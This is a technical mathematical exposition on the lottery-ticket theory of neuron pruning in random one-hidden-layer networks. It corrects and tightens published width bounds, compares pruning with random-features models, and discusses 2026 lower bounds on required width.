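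A small change repairs the proof by giving every neuron a window of the same length ℓ that contains its target and lies entirely inside [−1, 1]. Near the ends, the window shifts inward, so a target of 1 has the window from 1 − ℓ to 1. Every neuron then survives with probability ℓ/2, and no surviving output weight is more than ℓ from its target. Setting ℓ = ε′ gives the survival probability that the printed proof assumes.

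To get the final output, add up the surviving neurons' outputs over all the blocks, multiply by 2/ℓ to make up for the deletions and by C to undo the earlier division, and divide by m. The scale factor of the theorem is therefore

c = 2C/(ℓm).

The windows have to be very short because the errors in a block's n output weights can add up. When C is 1, the proof uses ε′ = ε/(4nL). For a ReLU model with n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.00025, so pruning keeps only one neuron in 8,000. About 79 blocks in 80 lose all their neurons, and the remaining one usually keeps a single neuron out of 100. Individual blocks therefore don't resemble a trained network, and only the average over a very large number of them is accurate.

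### How the errors shrink

Let f̄ be the average of the trained blocks' outputs. The scaled output of the pruned network differs from f̄ for two reasons. The first is that each surviving neuron's output weight can be off target by up to ℓ. That weight multiplies a neuron output of at most 2L, so after rescaling, the total error from the weights is at most about 2nLCℓ. A small enough ℓ makes this error as small as desired.

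The other reason is that chance decides which neurons survive. At any given input, the rescaled contribution of one neuron has a variance of at most

(2L)² × 2/ℓ = 8L²/ℓ,

before multiplication by C. A block has n such neurons, and averaging over m blocks divides the variance by m. This part of the error therefore has a mean square of at most 8nL²C²/(ℓm), which goes to zero as the number of blocks grows while ℓ stays fixed. Since the same bound holds at every input, it also holds on average over the distribution of inputs, and this is enough for squared loss. The bound is on an expected value, so by Markov's inequality the error in a particular random network exceeds 100 times the bound with probability at most 1%.

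This variance calculation replaces a flawed step in the printed proof. Malach and colleagues bound the same error at all inputs at once, using a lemma that assumes all the blocks share a single list of n feature values. But each block has its own hidden neurons, so the blocks return different feature values for the same input, and the lemma doesn't apply. The theorem is still true. The symmetrization argument that Yehudai and Shamir used for averages over random neurons also gives a bound for all inputs at once.

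The last step bounds the loss of f̄. Because squared loss is convex, the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and two blocks return 0.8 and 1.4. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10, while the average output, 1.1, has a squared error of 0.01. Every trained block has a loss of at most ε, so f̄ does too.

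If the pruned network's scaled output differs from f̄ by a root-mean-square error of η, its loss is at most (√ε + η)². With ε = 0.03 and η = 0.01, for example, this is 0.0336. Malach and colleagues use a cruder inequality that gives 4ε, then rescale ε. The trained blocks then have to reach a loss of ε/4, which may take a larger n or C than the theorem allows. The argument still proves that pruning can bring the loss as close to ε as desired. The difference between approaching ε and reaching it matters only if ε is already the lowest loss that any output weights can reach, as can happen when the answers contain noise. A pruned network will then usually end up slightly above ε.

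### The pruned network imitates an average

The pruned network imitates f̄, an average of many models that each have their own n hidden neurons, rather than any one of those models. This average can have a lower loss than every model in it, as in the example with outputs 0.8 and 1.4.

Research on averages of random-features models shows what f̄ looks like. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (Jacot, Simsek and colleagues, 2020) proves that when models are trained with a penalty on large output weights, their average is close to a kernel machine with a larger penalty, assuming the features follow a Gaussian distribution. The extra penalty shrinks as n grows, so averages of narrower models behave like more heavily penalized kernel machines.

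Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, examined models that have more neurons than training examples and little or no penalty. Without a penalty, many sets of output weights fit the data exactly. The researchers used the set with the smallest sum of squares. Averaging infinitely many such models gives exactly the same function as training the output layer of one infinitely wide network. With six training examples and ReLU features, they saw no difference between an average of 10,000 models and the infinitely wide model. The exact result requires the table of features to have full rank in every draw. Random ReLU features can violate this condition, but very close smooth approximations satisfy it.

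Dern and colleagues also proved that an average of finitely many models is close, with high probability, to a single model with the same total number of neurons. If n exceeds the number of training examples, training each block in the same way makes f̄ close to the model that training all k = mn output weights together would produce. The pruned network therefore approximates a trained model much wider than the theorem's n-neuron model, although the random deletions still add error.

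### Common misreadings

This theorem doesn't guarantee a small subnetwork, though people often associate lottery tickets with small ones. In the one-weight example, 137 surviving neurons replace a single trained neuron. In general, about kℓ/2 neurons survive, and this number grows with the number of blocks because the averaging needs many survivors. Malach and colleagues give no size bound for neuron-subnetworks, but their separate theorem on weight-subnetworks limits the number of surviving connections to at most a constant times the number in the target network.

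The informal summary after the theorem can also mislead because it leaves out both C and c. It describes an "if-and-only-if" between random-features models with k features and neuron-subnetworks of a random network whose width is polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Omitting C is the more serious of the two. The proof divides the trained output weights by C and later multiplies the output by C, which magnifies every pruning error by the same factor. Large output weights often work by nearly cancelling each other, so small relative errors in them can change the output a lot. For example, suppose two neurons return 0.50 and 0.49 at some input and have trained output weights of 100 and −100. The model's output is 1. If pruning reproduces each weight to within 1%, as 101 and −99, the output is 1.99. The required width must therefore grow with C, and the proof gives no useful guarantee for a model that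 needs exponentially large output weights, even if it has few neurons.

Leaving out c does less harm, because a wide enough network doesn't need it if we keep only neurons with small output weights. In the one-feature example, we could start with a million copies and keep those with output weights between 0.00246 and 0.00291. We keep each copy with probability 0.000224, so about 224 remain, with an average output weight of 0.00268. Without scaling, their output weights add up to 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

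The same idea works for blocks if we replace each target v̄ by r·v̄, where r is a small positive number, and shorten the windows in the same proportion. The survival probability and the size of each survivor's output weight are then both proportional to r, so the total output is proportional to mr². We can choose r so that this total has the right size with c = 1. As m grows, r shrinks like 1/√m and the number of survivors grows like √m, so their chance errors still average out. This requires a wider network, but the width remains polynomial.

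*Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* describes neuron pruning as "strictly more restrictive" than a random-features model because the surviving neurons inherit output weights that cannot be refitted. This is true when both methods start from the same random neurons, but not when pruning may start from a polynomially wider layer, as it does in the theorem.

The most consequential error is about which weights the theorem covers. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says it has been proved that "optimizing the weights is equivalent to pruning entire neurons" of a large random network. Malach and colleagues proved this only for the output weights of a network with one hidden layer. Their separate theorem on weight-subnetworks covers imitating networks with every layer trained, but it requires deleting individual connections and a random network with twice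 as many layers as the target. The survey combines the conclusion of the weight-subnetwork theorem with the pruning method of the output-weight theorem. Read literally, its sentence implies that pruning neurons could efficiently reproduce a single trained ReLU neuron. The converse rules this out, because random-features models cannot efficiently reproduce one either.

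## How wide must the random layer be for this to work?

The pruning theorem guarantees only that some polynomial width is enough. The explicit formula in its proof requires far more neurons than anyone could store, even for a random-features model with 100 neurons. Nearly all of this excess comes from the method of proof. A better rule for choosing neurons reduces the width in the same example by a factor of about three trillion.

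### The width in the printed proof

Malach and colleagues divide the wide network into m blocks of n neurons, with

m = [256 log(2n/δ) C⁴n⁴L⁴/ε⁴] × [log(1/δ)/(2δ³)].

The starting width is k = mn, which grows like n⁵C⁴L⁴/(ε⁴δ³) up to logarithmic factors. Suppose a ReLU model with n = 100 neurons and output weights no larger than 1 reaches a loss of 0.1 in 90% of random draws. Then C = L = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1. The first bracket equals 1.9 × 10¹⁵ and the second equals 1,151, so the width is 2.2 × 10²⁰. At four bytes each, the output weights alone would fill about 900 million one-terabyte drives.

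Even this is too small for the proof to work as printed. The windows of accepted output weights take up three quarters of the allowed error, which leaves ε/4 for the error from chance survival. In this example, the printed inequality requires 5.3 times as many blocks to keep that error below ε/4. It also uses ε′ for the survival probability instead of ε′/2, and correcting this multiplies the number of blocks by another 4. The constant should therefore be about 5,400 instead of 256, but the exponents don't change. A larger n doesn't help, since 256 could be enough only if log(2n/δ) were at least 144.

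### Where the large exponents come from

The factor log(1/δ)/(2δ³) is the easiest to remove. It is there to leave enough blocks after the proof deletes those without good output weights. If m exceeds log(1/δ)/(2δ²), which is 115 here, the deleted fraction is unlikely to exceed 2δ. Multiplying the number of blocks by 1/(1 − 2δ) = 1.25 then makes up for the deletions, whereas the printed proof multiplies it by 1,151.

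Three other choices in the proof raise the powers of n, C and 1/ε. First, the proof makes the pruned network's output accurate to within ε, although √ε is enough for squared loss. Second, it bounds the error for every possible list of feature values at once, which adds a factor of about n, although squared loss depends only on an average over inputs. Third, it replaces the mean square of a rescaled output weight with the largest possible square. Since most rescaled weights are zero and a few are very large, this multiplies the number of blocks by the reciprocal of the survival probability, here 8,000.

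The variance calculation for blocks avoids all three losses. With windows of length ℓ, inaccurate output weights cause an error of at most 2nLCℓ, and chance survival causes an error with a mean square of at most 8nL²C²/(ℓm). Setting ℓ = √ε/(4nLC) limits the error from the weights to √ε/2. By Markov's inequality, the error from chance survival is also at most √ε/2 with probability 1 − δ if

m = 128n²L³C³/(ε^(3/2) δ).

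The total error is then at most √ε, and the loss is at most (√ε + √ε)² = 4ε, the same as in the printed proof before its final rescaling. Including the extra 25% of blocks, the example needs 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons, less than a billionth of the number the printed formula gives with the same windows.

### Choosing neurons without windows

In the example of a single output weight of 0.6, windows of length 0.1 needed 2,740 copies of the neuron, and keeping every copy with an output weight above 0.63 needed 650. Keeping every copy with an output weight between 0 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77 instead needs only about 350 for the same precision. The expected contribution is again 0.15, so the rescaling factor is again 4, but the total varies less because 39% of the copies survive instead of 18%, and their output weights are smaller.

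To apply this rule to a whole network, we need a target weight for every possible hidden vector w, which we get by averaging over trained models. Call a draw of n hidden vectors successful if output weights no larger than C can bring its loss down to ε. Let f̄ be the average output of the trained models over all successful draws. Like the average over blocks, f̄ has a loss of at most ε.

A given hidden vector w can occur in many of these models, with a different trained output weight in each. Collecting all the terms that contain w gives

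f̄(x) = E_w[h(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩)].

To find h(w), put w in one of the n positions, average its trained output weight over all draws of the other neurons, and count unsuccessful draws as zero. Then add up the results for the n positions and divide by the probability of success. Each average is at most C in absolute value and the probability is at least 1 − δ, so |h(w)| is at most

H = nC/(1 − δ).

The blocks are no longer needed, because h doesn't depend on which other neurons the wide network contains. The rule is to keep neuron i if its output weight uᵢ has the same sign as h(wᵢ) and

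|uᵢ| ≤ √(|h(wᵢ)|/H).

Let t be this square root. Since uᵢ is uniform on [−1, 1], the expected size of the kept weight is the integral of u/2 from 0 to t, which is t²/4. The expected kept weight, including its sign, is h(wᵢ)/(4H). If the scale factor is c = 4H/k, the expected output of the pruned network is exactly f̄(x) at every input, whereas with windows it was only close to f̄(x).

The remaining error comes from chance. The scaled output is an average of k independent random functions 4H·bᵢuᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), none of which exceeds 8HL in absolute value. Bailey, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation power of random neural networks*, combine a classical sampling argument with McDiarmid's inequality to bound the error of such averages. In this case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square difference from f̄ is at most

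(8HL/√k)(1 + √(2 log(1/δ))).

This is at most √ε when

k ≥ 64H²L²(1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))²/ε,

which is of order n²C²L² log(1/δ)/ε. The loss is then at most 4ε, as before. In the example, H is 111 and the squared bracket is 9.9, so k is 7.8 × 10⁷. For the ReLU, whose outputs here lie between 0 and 1, the functions are at most 4H in absolute value, and a quarter of this width is enough.

| Method | Order of the width | Width in the example |
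|---|---|---|
| Printed proof | n⁵C⁴L⁴/(ε⁴δ³), times logarithms | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Windows with the variance calculation | n³C³L³/(ε^(3/2) δ) | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Rule without windows | n²C²L² log(1/δ)/ε | 8 × 10⁷ |

No rule that decides whether to keep each neuron from that neuron's weights alone can have a smaller variance and still give f̄ on average for every h with |h| ≤ H. For a given expected contribution, its mean square is smallest when the kept neurons have the smallest output weights. The factor c can't be smaller than 4H/k, because keeping every output weight of the right sign gives an expected kept weight of only 1/4.

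The width may still be much larger than necessary because H allows for all n trained output weights being as large as C. In many models these weights shrink as n grows. If they are of size C/n, H stays close to C and the width doesn't depend on n.

### Targets that are averages over random neurons

Malach and colleagues have a separate theorem for targets of the form E_w[h(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩)] with |h| ≤ C, and it bounds the error at all inputs at once. They use blocks of about L²C²/ε² neurons, so that each block has output weights that approximate the target. If k₁ is the size of a block, they need about L⁴k₁⁴/ε⁴ blocks. The total width therefore grows like

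L¹⁴C¹⁰/ε¹⁴,

apart from logarithms. For a ReLU target with C = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, this comes to more than 10²⁸ neurons even if every logarithm counts as 1.

Much of this growth arises because the pruning proof bounds the output weights in a block by 1, even though Yehudai and Shamir proved that they are at most C/k₁. Using the smaller bound cancels the factor k₁⁴ in the number of blocks and reduces the width to the order of L⁶C⁶/ε⁶.

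The target already has the required form, so the rule without windows applies with H = C. The functions in the average contain the factor 4C·bᵢuᵢ instead of h(wᵢ), so Yehudai and Shamir's bound holds with 4C in place of C. The error in this bound falls as 1/√k, so pruning needs 16 times the width their bound gives for training the output weights. With C = 1, δ = 0.01 and an error of 0.1, the width rises from 4,950 to about 79,000.

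At a single input, the gap for these targets shrinks from a polynomial increase in width to a constant factor. The sampling estimate, which gives neuron i the output weight h(wᵢ)/k, has a variance of at most C²E_w[σ²]/k. The bound for the pruning rule is 8/3 times as large, so pruning needs at most 2.7 times as many neurons for the same guarantee. Both figures come from comparing upper bounds, however, and output weights fitted to the target can be much more accurate than the sampling estimate.

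### Finite datasets

For N examples with labels of ±1, the width depends on λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix G of expected feature products. Malach and colleagues take blocks of k₁ neurons, where k₁ is of order N²/λ², so that training can fit every label exactly. They then need about L⁸N⁴k₁⁴/(λ⁴ε⁴) blocks to bring the pruned network within ε of every label. Multiplying by k₁ gives a width of order

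L⁸N¹⁴/(λ¹⁴ε⁴),

again apart from logarithms. The proof ignores the fact that the trained output weights shrink like 1/k₁ here too. Taking this into account reduces the power of N/λ from 14 to 6.

To use the rule without windows, we need a function h that reproduces the labels. Let α = G⁻¹y and

h(w) = Σⱼ αⱼσ(⟨w, xⱼ⟩).

Then E_w[h(w)σ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩)] is the i-th entry of Gα, which is yᵢ. The vector α has Euclidean norm at most √N/λ, and for the ReLU the vector of a neuron's outputs on the N examples has norm at most √N, so |h(w)| is at most H = N/λ.

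At each example, the scaled output of the pruned network is an average of k independent numbers between −4H and 4H, with expected value yᵢ. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−kε²/(32H²)). Allowing for all N examples gives

k = 32N² log(2N/δ)/(λ²ε²).

For other activation functions, the width is of order L⁴N²/(λ²ε²) times the same logarithm.

A classifier needs only the right sign, so any error below 1 is acceptable. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the formula then gives 390 million neurons before dividing by λ². The lemma on exact fits by training gave a larger number, 8.5 billion, only because it is so loose.

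Bounding the variance of each term in the average reduces the exponent again. The mean square of h is yᵀG⁻¹y, which is at most N/λ, so h is typically no larger than √(N/λ), although its maximum may be N/λ. The variance of one term is therefore at most (8/3)(N/λ)^(5/4). Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the largest value, then gives a width of order (N/λ)^(5/4) log(N/δ)/ε².

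These exponents make a large difference even for small datasets. Suppose there are 100 examples, each made of ten numbers, and the hidden weights lie between −1/√d and 1/√d, as the theorem assumes. Then λ is at most 1/60, so N/λ is at least 6,000.

| Method | Power of N/λ | Value when N/λ = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed proof | 14 | 8 × 10⁵² |
| Printed proof with the smaller output weights | 6 | 5 × 10²² |
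| Rule without windows, Hoeffding's inequality | 2 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Rule without windows, Bernstein's inequality | 5/4 | 5 × 10⁴ |

The last column leaves out constants, logarithms and powers of 1/ε.

### How many datasets can k neurons fit?

Every upper bound so far comes from a rule applied to each neuron separately. Choosing the neurons jointly can require far fewer of them, because errors from different neurons can then cancel. Suppose the total for the single output weight of 0.6 must be accurate to within a millionth. The rule that keeps small weights needs about 900 billion copies to reduce the standard deviation to that level. But 30 copies have about a billion subsets, whose totals mostly lie within a few units of zero. Typically a few hundred of these totals are within a millionth of 0.6, without any scale factor.

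A trained output layer with k neurons can fit any N ≤ k real numbers exactly, as long as the examples' feature lists are linearly independent. Pruning is more limited, even when the neurons to delete are chosen jointly, because it gives at most 2ᵏ functions. The possible answers between −1 and 1 at N inputs form an N-dimensional cube, and each function is within ε of at most a fraction εᴺ of it. To come within ε of every possible list of answers, a network therefore needs at least about N log₂(1/ε) neurons before pruning, or 6.6 per example when ε = 0.01. The scale factor hardly changes this count because it adds only one adjustable number.

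The gap is smaller for classification. Cover showed in 1965 how many of the 2ᴾ ways of labeling P points a trained output layer can reproduce. If any k of the P feature lists are linearly independent, the number is

2 Σᵢ (P−1 choose i), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

Training the last layer of a network with k random neurons can reproduce all 2ᴾ labelings of P examples when P is at most k, and exactly half of them when P = 2k. When k is large, the fraction it can reproduce drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around P = 2k, so the capacity is two random labels per weight, as *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains. Pruning can reproduce at most 2ᵏ of the 2ᴾ labelings. With ten more examples than neurons, that is less than one in a thousand, so pruning's capacity can't exceed one label per neuron.

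It is harder to determine whether pruning comes close to one label per neuron. The best-studied similar case is the Ising perceptron, a single output unit whose weights are each +1 or −1. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used a non-rigorous method from statistical physics to predict a capacity of about 0.833 random labels per weight. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) proved that the capacity is at least this large with positive probability, and later work improved this to high probability. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proved the matching upper bound under a further mathematical condition. If pruning behaved the same way, it would need 2/0.833 ≈ 2.4 times as many neurons as training to fit random labels.

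A pruned network is close to an Ising perceptron but isn't quite one. Write bᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2, where sᵢ is +1 if neuron i stays and −1 if it goes. Then

2g̃(x) = g(x) + Σᵢ sᵢuᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩).

The sum is an Ising perceptron applied to the features multiplied by their random output weights. But the output g(x) of the full random network adds a different fixed offset for each input. This offset is typically about as large as the sum is when the signs are random, so the 0.833 threshold can't be carried over without a new calculation.

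The threshold also assumes that all the numbers the perceptron receives are independent. Random features are not independent, because all the examples pass through the same hidden neurons, so similar inputs produce similar features. Dependence can change the capacity. In *Perceptron capacity revisited* (2007), the predicted capacity with weights of ±1 rises from 0.833 for independent input patterns to 0.940 for orthogonal ones. Exhaustive searches over networks with up to 20 weights gave estimates of 0.819 and 0.938, respectively.

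When the weights are trained and the labels are random, correlated features don't change the capacity, because Cover's count requires only linear independence. Correlation can change the capacity if the labels depend on the inputs. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* calculates that the capacity can fall below two labels per weight when similar patterns have different labels, though linear independence still guarantees at least one label per weight.

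### Pruning as a subset-sum problem

Pruning to fit real-valued answers is a multidimensional version of the subset-sum problem. On N examples, neuron i contributes the vector

aᵢ = uᵢ(σ(⟨wᵢ, x₁⟩), …, σ(⟨wᵢ, x_N⟩)),

and the task is to choose vectors that add up to the list of answers y. With one example, the vectors are single numbers. Lueker proved in 1998 that, for numbers drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], a constant times log(1/ε) of them is enough, with high probability, to approximate every target in that interval to within 2ε.

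Becchetti, da Cunha and colleagues (2022), in *On the Multidimensional Random Subset Sum Problem*, extended this result to vectors whose N entries are independent standard normal numbers. To approximate every target in the cube [−1, 1]ᴺ, it is enough to have

k of order N³ log(1/ε)(log(1/ε) + log N).

If random features behaved like these vectors, the required width would grow only as log²(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² under the rule that treats neurons separately. For example, reducing the error ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies log²(1/ε) by 4 and 1/ε² by a million.

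The proof begins by counting the subsets whose sum is close to a given target. Their expected number is large once k is of order N log(1/ε), which matches the lower bound from counting. This doesn't guarantee that a good subset is likely to exist, because different subsets share vectors, which makes their sums dependent, and a few unusual draws could account for most of the expected number. Becchetti and colleagues reduce this dependence by using only subsets that contain a fraction 1/(6√N) of the vectors and overlap very little. The variance of the count is then small enough to guarantee a good subset with probability at least 1/3 once k is of order N² log(1/ε), up to a further logarithm. Repeating the argument on many separate groups of vectors covers all targets at once and adds another factor of N log(1/ε). Pruning for one dataset has only one target, so it wouldn't need most of that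 last factor.

Random ReLU features don't satisfy the assumptions. The N entries of aᵢ depend on only d hidden weights and one output weight. With ten inputs and 1,000 examples, 11 random numbers determine all 1,000 entries, so the entries can't be independent. If the hidden weights have a symmetric distribution, about half of the entries are also exactly zero, because the ReLU neuron is inactive on those examples. Becchetti and colleagues mention a weaker bound, of order N⁶ log(1/ε), for the broad family of log-concave distributions, but random features with fewer weights than examples generally fall outside this family too.

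In their work on convolutional networks, da Cunha and colleagues allow vectors whose entries are dependent because independent normal values are all multiplied by the same normal random number. A shared output weight has the same effect on the entries of aᵢ, but the ReLU and the shared hidden weights add dependence that the result doesn't cover.

None of these results therefore proves a width bound for joint selection from random ReLU features that grows only with a power of log(1/ε). *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists as open the related question of how the required width depends on the number of survivors when pruning removes whole groups of weights. In June 2026, *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* still described the expressive power of neuron pruning as "largely open".

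## Is there a minimum width that no choice of neurons can avoid?

If the pruned network has to be accurate at every input in a ball, its width must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε whichever neurons are chosen, even when the target is a single ReLU neuron. For a finite dataset, choosing neurons jointly might reduce the required width to a power of log(1/ε).

### The 2026 lower bounds

*Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, by Ferré, Giroire, Mallmann-Trenn and Natale, uses a single ReLU neuron without a bias as the target, σ(⟨w*, x⟩), where the weight vector w* has length √d. The neurons in the random network are also ReLUs without biases. Their hidden weights are standard normal, so the hidden weight vectors also have length about √d. A neuron-subnetwork has to ε-approximate the target on a ball of radius R, without a scale factor.

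Ferré and colleagues prove that when all output weights are 1, the starting width must be at least of order d/ε, or exponential in d if that is smaller. Below this width, the probability that some neuron-subnetwork succeeds is exponentially small in d. For standard normal output weights, the June 2026 version of the paper proves a lower bound of order √d log(d)/ε, whereas the March version claimed d/ε. The difference is large in high dimensions. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, d/ε is 100,000 and √d log(d)/ε is about 9,200, before constant factors.

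### Following the bends along lines

The proof of the d/ε bound uses only inputs on d/2 straight lines. On line i, input coordinates 2i − 1 and 2i are t and 1, and all the others are zero. A hidden neuron with weights w computes max(w₂ᵢ₋₁t + w₂ᵢ, 0) on this line. Its graph against t is straight except for one bend at t = −w₂ᵢ/w₂ᵢ₋₁. Normal hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so we can rotate the coordinates until every entry of w* is 1. The target is then max(t + 1, 0) on every line and bends at t = −1.

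The part of each line inside the ball can be divided into on the order of R/ε bins of length ε. If the pruned network's slope changes by 1 in the middle of a bin where the target is straight, the error somewhere in that bin is at least ε/16, because no straight line fits such a bend well. Ferré and colleagues call such a bin broken. The pruned network can therefore succeed only if it has a bend close to the target's own and every sizeable stray bend is cancelled by another in the same bin.

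We can bound the chance of this by adding the r kept neurons one at a time and counting the broken bins on one line. The count starts at 1, because the target's own bend has not been matched yet, and it has to end at 0. Each new neuron has at least a constant probability of bending in an unbroken bin and breaking it. Repairing a bin is less likely, because the new bend has to land in one of the few bins that are already broken.

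Ferré and colleagues replace the count with a birth-death process, a random walk that goes up by one, goes down by one or stays the same at each step. They cap it at T, a small fraction of the number of bins, so that going up is always at least twice as likely as going down. The cap can only make success easier, so the bound is still valid. The walk drifts upward, and its chance of being at zero after r steps falls exponentially with r until r reaches about T.

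For example, suppose the walk goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.1. After 100 neurons it is typically near 20, and the chance that it is at zero is below 0.3%. The bends on different lines depend on different hidden weights, so the walks are independent. With d = 100 there are 50 lines, and the chance that all the walks are at zero is below 10⁻¹²⁶. A network with 400 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ subsets of 100 neurons, so almost certainly none of them works.

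In general, a given subset of r neurons succeeds with probability at most exp(−a·d·min(r, T)), where a is a positive constant. The proof adds this up over all subsets in two parts:

- There are at most kʳ subsets of each size r below T. Their total chance of success is small as long as log k is less than a certain multiple of d, which is where the exponential cap in the theorem comes from.
- There are at most 2ᵏ larger subsets, each with a chance of at most exp(−a·d·T). Their total is small as long as k is below a multiple of d·T, which is of order d/ε.

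This method can't give a bound much above d/ε, because the lines contain only about that many bins in which something could go wrong.

An appendix extends the proof to output weights of either sign, provided that their absolute values stay above a fixed positive number. Normally distributed output weights don't satisfy this condition, and a neuron with a tiny output weight hardly bends the total. The lines are no longer independent either, because a neuron has the same output weight on every line. The chance that r kept neurons all have small output weights is exponentially small only in r, but the sum over subsets needs it to be exponentially small in r·d.

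### A simpler condition for normal output weights

For normal output weights, the June version uses a condition that doesn't depend on which neurons pruning keeps. In suitably rotated coordinates, w* has √d as its first entry and zeros elsewhere. Each i from 2 to d then gives a line on which the first coordinate is t, coordinate i is 1 and the rest are zero. The target is √d·max(t, 0) on all d − 1 lines.

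If the pruned network's output is straight between t = −ε/√d and t = ε/√d, its error is at least ε/4 somewhere in this interval. So to keep the error below ε/4, on every line at least one neuron has to bend inside the interval. A neuron that does this on line i has |wᵢ| at most ε/√d times |w₁|.

A random neuron meets this condition on a given line with probability of about 0.64ε/√d, so k neurons produce about 0.64kε/√d suitable bends per line. An average of one per line isn't enough, because many lines would still have none. Covering all d − 1 lines takes an average of about log d, just as collecting a complete set of d coupons takes about d log d random draws. This gives a width of order √d log(d)/ε. (The weight w₁ affects all the lines, so the proof first fixes it for every neuron and then uses the independence of the other weights.)

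For example, when d = 100 and ε = 0.1, a neuron bends in the right interval on a given line with probability 0.64%. A network of 360 neurons lacks a suitable bend on about 10 of the 99 lines, and the chance that it has one on every line is below one in 10,000.

This argument does not depend on the output weights, because if no hidden neuron bends in the interval on some line, no output weights can create a bend there. The bound therefore also applies to training the output layer, and it still holds with a scale factor.

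### Equal output weights require exponential width

When every output weight is 1, a short calculation gives a much stronger bound than d/ε. Every kept neuron then contributes a nonnegative amount, so none can cancel another. Wherever the target is zero, each kept neuron must therefore contribute at most ε.

Let u be the direction of w*, and let v be the part of a kept neuron's hidden vector perpendicular to u. At the input of length R in the direction of v, the target is zero and the neuron returns R‖v‖. Hence ‖v‖ ≤ ε/R, so the hidden vector lies within ε/R of the line through u.

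This is extremely unlikely in high dimensions, because v consists of d − 1 independent standard normal numbers that must all be close to zero. Multiplying the largest value of their joint density by the volume of a ball of radius ε/R shows that the probability is less than

(1.65ε/(R√(d − 1)))^(d−1).

Pruning has to keep at least one usable neuron, so the starting width must be at least on the order of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random neuron is usable. With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, p is 8.4 × 10⁻¹³, and an even chance of finding one usable neuron requires at least 590 billion neurons. With d = 100, the required number exceeds 10¹⁷⁵, compared with d/ε = 1,000.

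Keeping only the neuron closest to the target works once some hidden vector lies within ε/R of w*. For d = 10, this has a 50% chance of happening at a width of about 4 × 10¹⁵. So when all output weights are 1, no other way of choosing neurons can do much better than keeping one neuron.

A scale factor c lowers these numbers but doesn't remove the exponential growth. Write aⱼ for the length of neuron j's part along u (negative if it points the other way) and vⱼ for the rest. Averaged over all inputs of length R at right angles to u, neuron j contributes at least cR‖vⱼ‖/√(2π(d − 1)). The target is zero at these inputs, so the contributions add up to at most ε. At the input Ru, the target is R√d, so c times the sum of the positive aⱼ must be at least √d − ε/R. Dividing one condition by the other shows that some kept neuron has

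‖vⱼ‖/aⱼ ≤ √(2π(d − 1))·ε/(R√d − ε),

which is about 2.5ε/R. In the example with d = 10, this neuron must be within 14 degrees of the target, and an even chance of finding one takes at least 1.5 million neurons. With d = 100, it takes more than 10⁶⁰.

The same calculation works if each neuron has its own positive factor, so training the output layer would also need exponential width if its weights couldn't be negative.

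### Random signs and the conjecture about dimension

This argument fails when the signs are random, because a neuron's output can be far above ε where the target is zero as long as other neurons cancel it. The simplest example is two neurons with similar hidden vectors and opposite output weights. Such pairs are rare in high dimensions, but large groups of different neurons can also cancel, and no condition on individual neurons rules this out.

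Ferré and colleagues conjecture that the required width is exponential in d and that keeping a single neuron is asymptotically optimal as d grows. They prove the exponential width only when pruning may keep just one neuron, with any output weight. Some input is perpendicular to that neuron's hidden vector but not to the target's, so the neuron returns zero where the target doesn't. The angle between the two vectors must therefore be at most about 2ε, and the probability of an angle that small is exponentially small in d.

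The conjecture draws on results about random-features models. Yehudai and Shamir proved that approximating a single ReLU neuron requires either exponentially many neurons or exponentially large output weights, and *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) showed that it requires exponentially many neurons whatever the output weights are. But Yehudai and Shamir's target neuron has a bias and a weight vector of norm d², so it is much steeper than a neuron whose weight vector has norm √d.

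For this gentler target, a calculation suggests that random signs make a real difference:

1. Without biases, the target and the network both scale with the length of the input, so it is enough to consider inputs Rz, where z has length 1. The target is then R√d·max(t, 0), where t = ⟨u, z⟩ lies between −1 and 1.
2. Since max(t, 0) = (t + |t|)/2, we only need to approximate |t|. A classical result of Bernstein gives an even polynomial of degree q that is within about 0.28/q of |t|. With q ≈ 0.28R√d/ε, the error in the target is at most ε/2.
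3. On the sphere, an average over random ReLU neurons, E_w[h(w)σ(⟨w, z⟩)], can reproduce this polynomial plus the linear term exactly. Averaging multiplies each spherical harmonic (the sphere's version of a sine wave) in h by a constant, and for the ReLU this constant is nonzero for degree 1 and all even degrees. Dividing by the constants gives h.
4. The largest value of |h| is at most the number of monomials of degree up to q, times a polynomial factor. For fixed ε and R, q is proportional to √d, so this is exp(O(√d log d)).
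5. Pruning can approximate such an average at a width polynomial in the largest value of |h|. It doesn't need a scale factor if it keeps only neurons with small output weights.

The resulting width is very large, but it grows more slowly than any exponential in d, so with random signs the conjecture can't hold for a fixed ε as d grows. The conjecture remains open when ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, because q then grows at least in proportion to d and the calculation gives a width that is at least exponential in d.

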